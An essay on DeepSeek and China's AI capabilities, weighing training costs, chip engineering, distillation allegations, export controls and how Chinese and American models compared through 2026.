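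The Economist cited Fu on these closed apps in May 2023, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence*. Text that search engines can't reach is also hard for AI developers to collect, a point that may be Fu's or the magazine's. The magazine itself concluded that China was two or three years behind America because it was short of data, chips and expertise. It attributed the shortage of expertise partly to fewer Chinese engineers going to America to study or work and then coming home.

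In the same year Fu published an essay called *The Ever Changing Theories of China and AI*. The title doesn't reveal which theories she accepted, but The Economist's soon needed changing. After January 2025 many people argued roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek's models came close to the best American ones.
2. People trained in China made them.
3. Other Chinese laboratories can do the same.
4. So China can produce leading AI research from its own talent.

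Nobody can say whether Fu made this argument in her threads.

The claim about training is the easiest to accept, at least for R1's core contributors, whose known degrees are all from the mainland or Hong Kong. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at the software platform GitHub, told ChinaTalk that the team had improved its models quickly by using the latest open research. Even if the team learned much of its trade from foreign papers, American laboratories read the same ones. The Economist worried about a shrinking supply of people with American experience, but DeepSeek evidently needed few of them.

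DeepSeek also had enough text to train on. It trained V3 on more than 13 trillion tokens, and a company in Hangzhou can collect text from the English-language web too. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* counts data as an American advantage because most scientific publications and internet text are in English. The essay is more persuasive on health, industrial and physical-world data, which nobody can simply download.

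### How close the models came

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on "producing an o1-level reasoning model" and said it had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's o1. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) collected this and other reactions from the week of the crash in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*. The compliment carries some weight because Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor and thought the excitement about cost was overblown.

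Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, placed DeepSeek further back, arguing that week that V3 came close to matching American models seven to ten months older. Followers also need less compute than pioneers. Participants at the closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors the day before the crash put the figure at about a tenth.

Following still isn't easy, though. Meta could read the same papers and had far more chips, and many people had expected it to lead in open-weight models. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that V3 had overturned that expectation.

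V3 also contained engineering that DeepSeek could not have learned by observing a competitor's model. Kevin Xu describes how DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, probably in 256 machines of eight. Chips exchange data faster within a machine than between machines. Training splits each calculation across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results and sit idle while they wait for them. DeepSeek wrote its own software to balance traffic between the two kinds of connection, and developed its own scheduling method, DualPipe. It also stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32, which saves memory but makes each number less precise, so DeepSeek had to show that this wouldn't make the model worse.

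The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links to other chips, a change Nvidia made to comply with American rules. DeepSeek therefore put much of its effort into communication between chips.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent those 2,048 chips for about 57 days, but DeepSeek used its own cluster. At $30,000 a chip, Lambert's figure for the market price of an H100, that cluster would have cost about $61 million. The $5.6 million also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1.

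Lambert estimated some of the missing costs. Labs test ideas on many small models before training a large one, and Lambert thought these experiments probably took two to four times as much compute as the final run. At the rental price assumed for V3, that adds $11 million to $22 million.

Lambert's estimate for a whole year of DeepSeek's operations was far higher, at $500 million or even more than $1 billion, but it is less reliable. Lambert assumed the company's chips would cost over $1 billion to buy. At $30,000 each, that is more than 33,000 chips, sixteen times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 chips of an older type before the controls, and outsiders could only guess at the rest.

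Amodei made a more useful comparison, between the training costs of two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model at the time, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 was perhaps five to ten times cheaper, rather than a hundred. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was weaker than the American models by a factor of two. A model a year newer and that much weaker should cost about an eighth as much, which is roughly what DeepSeek reported.

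These factors are a competitor's estimates, and small changes in them would make V3 look better or worse than the trend. But the argument about China doesn't depend on V3 being exceptionally cheap. Amodei accepted that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving, and that this had never happened before.

### Distillation

A more damaging objection is that DeepSeek learned directly from American models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, against its terms of use, and the American administration warned that such copying had to stop. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* summarises the allegation as more than 16 million conversations through more than 24,000 fake accounts. Those totals cover all three companies, so we can't infer DeepSeek's alleged share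 from them.

Developers often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on R1's outputs. But OpenAI and Anthropic object to others using their models without permission, and showing that distillation is common doesn't answer that objection.

Whether distillation broke the rules is a separate question from how much of DeepSeek's ability it explains. Distillation can pass on a model's answers and style of reasoning, but not the skill of running 2,048 chips efficiently. OpenAI also did not show users o1's full reasoning, so there was less of it to copy. Anthropic's accusation came after R1 and is better evidence about later models.

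A lab that relied mainly on distillation could stay close to American labs but would struggle to pass them, because it would run out of better models to learn from.

### Whether DeepSeek was an exception

Kevin Xu made the best-known case against generalising from DeepSeek. He pointed out that DeepSeek did not have to sell anything because it had High-Flyer's money. At most laboratories, researchers who want chips for experiments compete with sales staff who want them for customers, but Xu saw no such competition at DeepSeek.

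DeepSeek also ran its own data centre, as trading firms often do, while OpenAI relied on Microsoft's and Anthropic on Amazon's. So DeepSeek's engineers knew their machines well enough to rewrite the software underneath a model. Xu thought few labs in either country had this combination, and warned that most people "should pause before extrapolating a larger pattern".

Xu expected the arrangement to last another year or two, and it lasted about sixteen months. Jiang reports that in June 2026 DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), including the new money. In Chinese the sum is 500 yi (a yi is a hundred million), which is easy to mistranslate as 500 billion, more than the whole company was worth. Liang put in about 20 billion himself, so the roughly 30 billion from outside investors bought only about 7.5% of DeepSeek.

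The funding came too late to affect V3 or R1, and Xu's account of how DeepSeek made them still looks sound. The stronger evidence against treating DeepSeek as an exception comes from Chinese companies that had shareholders, customers or both, but never a hedge fund. Lim's article in the week of the crash already covered a flurry of new Chinese models. In June, the World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (2025) pointed to Alibaba's Qwen3 and MiniMax's M1. The next month, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released those of GLM-4.5.

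Other Chinese laboratories also had DeepSeek's papers. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a modified version of V3's architecture, so DeepSeek deserves part of the credit for its success. Later Chinese models are therefore not wholly independent evidence of China's AI capabilities. Still, China clearly has more than one capable team, since several of its firms can quickly use and improve a published design. The other laboratories haven't shown as clearly that they would have found the design themselves.

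Investors also see value in Chinese AI companies other than DeepSeek. In June 2026 Zhipu was worth $95 billion on the stock market, more than DeepSeek, while Moonshot was valued at $30 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion. These valuations reflect hopes of profit as well as research. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek's V4 Flash model of July 2026 above MiniMax's larger M3, which has 428 billion parameters to V4 Flash's 304 billion, as Willison noted.

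### Talent, chips and export controls

Good researchers get more out of each chip, and more chips let them test more ideas and train larger models. A strong model made with few chips is therefore good evidence of the researchers' skill, but they might still have done better with more. In a January 2025 discussion that ChinaTalk translated, Chinese insiders said that no company had enough compute, and Liang has complained about chips in public and to investors.

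People nevertheless used DeepSeek to argue both for and against export controls. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote in early 2025 that better software was cancelling out controls on hardware. If engineers can train a leading model on weaker chips, the government has to keep banning new chips, which Gupta called "Whack-a-Chip". Gupta wanted officials to decide which uses of AI they meant to prevent, then regularly test what hardware those uses required as software improved.

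V3 is weaker support for this than it looks. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, when the US extended the controls to it. DeepSeek's use of the chip shows that the original rules left a gap, but it doesn't show much about what happens once a company can't get more chips.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips, and thought the controls would determine whether China could build them. He thought DeepSeek's savings didn't change this, because American companies could use the same methods on much larger clusters. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and would benefit from tighter controls, but his point about shared methods is hard to dispute because DeepSeek publishes so much of its work.

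If efficiency replaces chips, Chinese companies should catch up as software improves, but if it makes each chip more valuable, the side with more chips should gain most from every improvement. V3 could not resolve this central question, because one training run shows only what DeepSeek could do with the chips it had.

Scarcity surely gave DeepSeek a reason to economise, but some of the skill predated the controls. Xu told ChinaTalk that High-Flyer had probably run its own data centre since 2019, three years before the controls, and had learned to get the most from its hardware in order to trade. The popular claim that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient, a version of which appears in the World Economic Forum article, therefore explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency.

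Zegart and Johnston make a narrower argument that holds however this dispute is resolved. In a summary published by the Hoover Institution, they warn that export controls and investment in computing can't fully address China's growing supply of researchers. Someone who accepts this can still support the controls, because a rival with good researchers has more use for the chips.

### Chinese and American AI in 2026

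Chinese models have done best where price matters. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 they had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so its figures reflect value more than ability. Willison thought V4 Flash might offer the best value of any model, at 14 cents per million tokens read and 27 cents per million written.

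The openness that helped these models spread may not last. Leaders of Chinese labs told visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. But the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. In August, DeepSeek at first offered its latest V4 Pro only through its own paid service, though Willison expected the weights to follow.

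A country can also make excellent models and use them poorly. Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that wide adoption by businesses matters most for a technology as general as AI, and that China is weak here because of regulation, a shortage of skilled workers and its slow adoption of earlier information technology. The scientist Mu-ming Poo takes nearly the opposite view in CSET's *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, a translated interview, and treats DeepSeek as an example of China's long-standing strength in putting new technology to wide use. China's data regulator says the country now processes 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, but a few internet companies could account for most of that increase, and Ding's argument is about the rest of the economy.

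American models are still more capable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that R1 had placed Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier", but few people in either country describe them that way now. In August 2026 the Chinese news site Guancha.cn acknowledged, in its introduction to an interview with a Fudan University scholar, that Chinese models still trailed the most advanced American ones. Liang told investors that DeepSeek matched American results 12 to 18 months later, a longer delay than the seven to ten months Amodei had estimated for V3 in January 2025. The estimates come from different people with different purposes, so they don't prove that the gap has grown, but they give no sign that DeepSeek has closed it.
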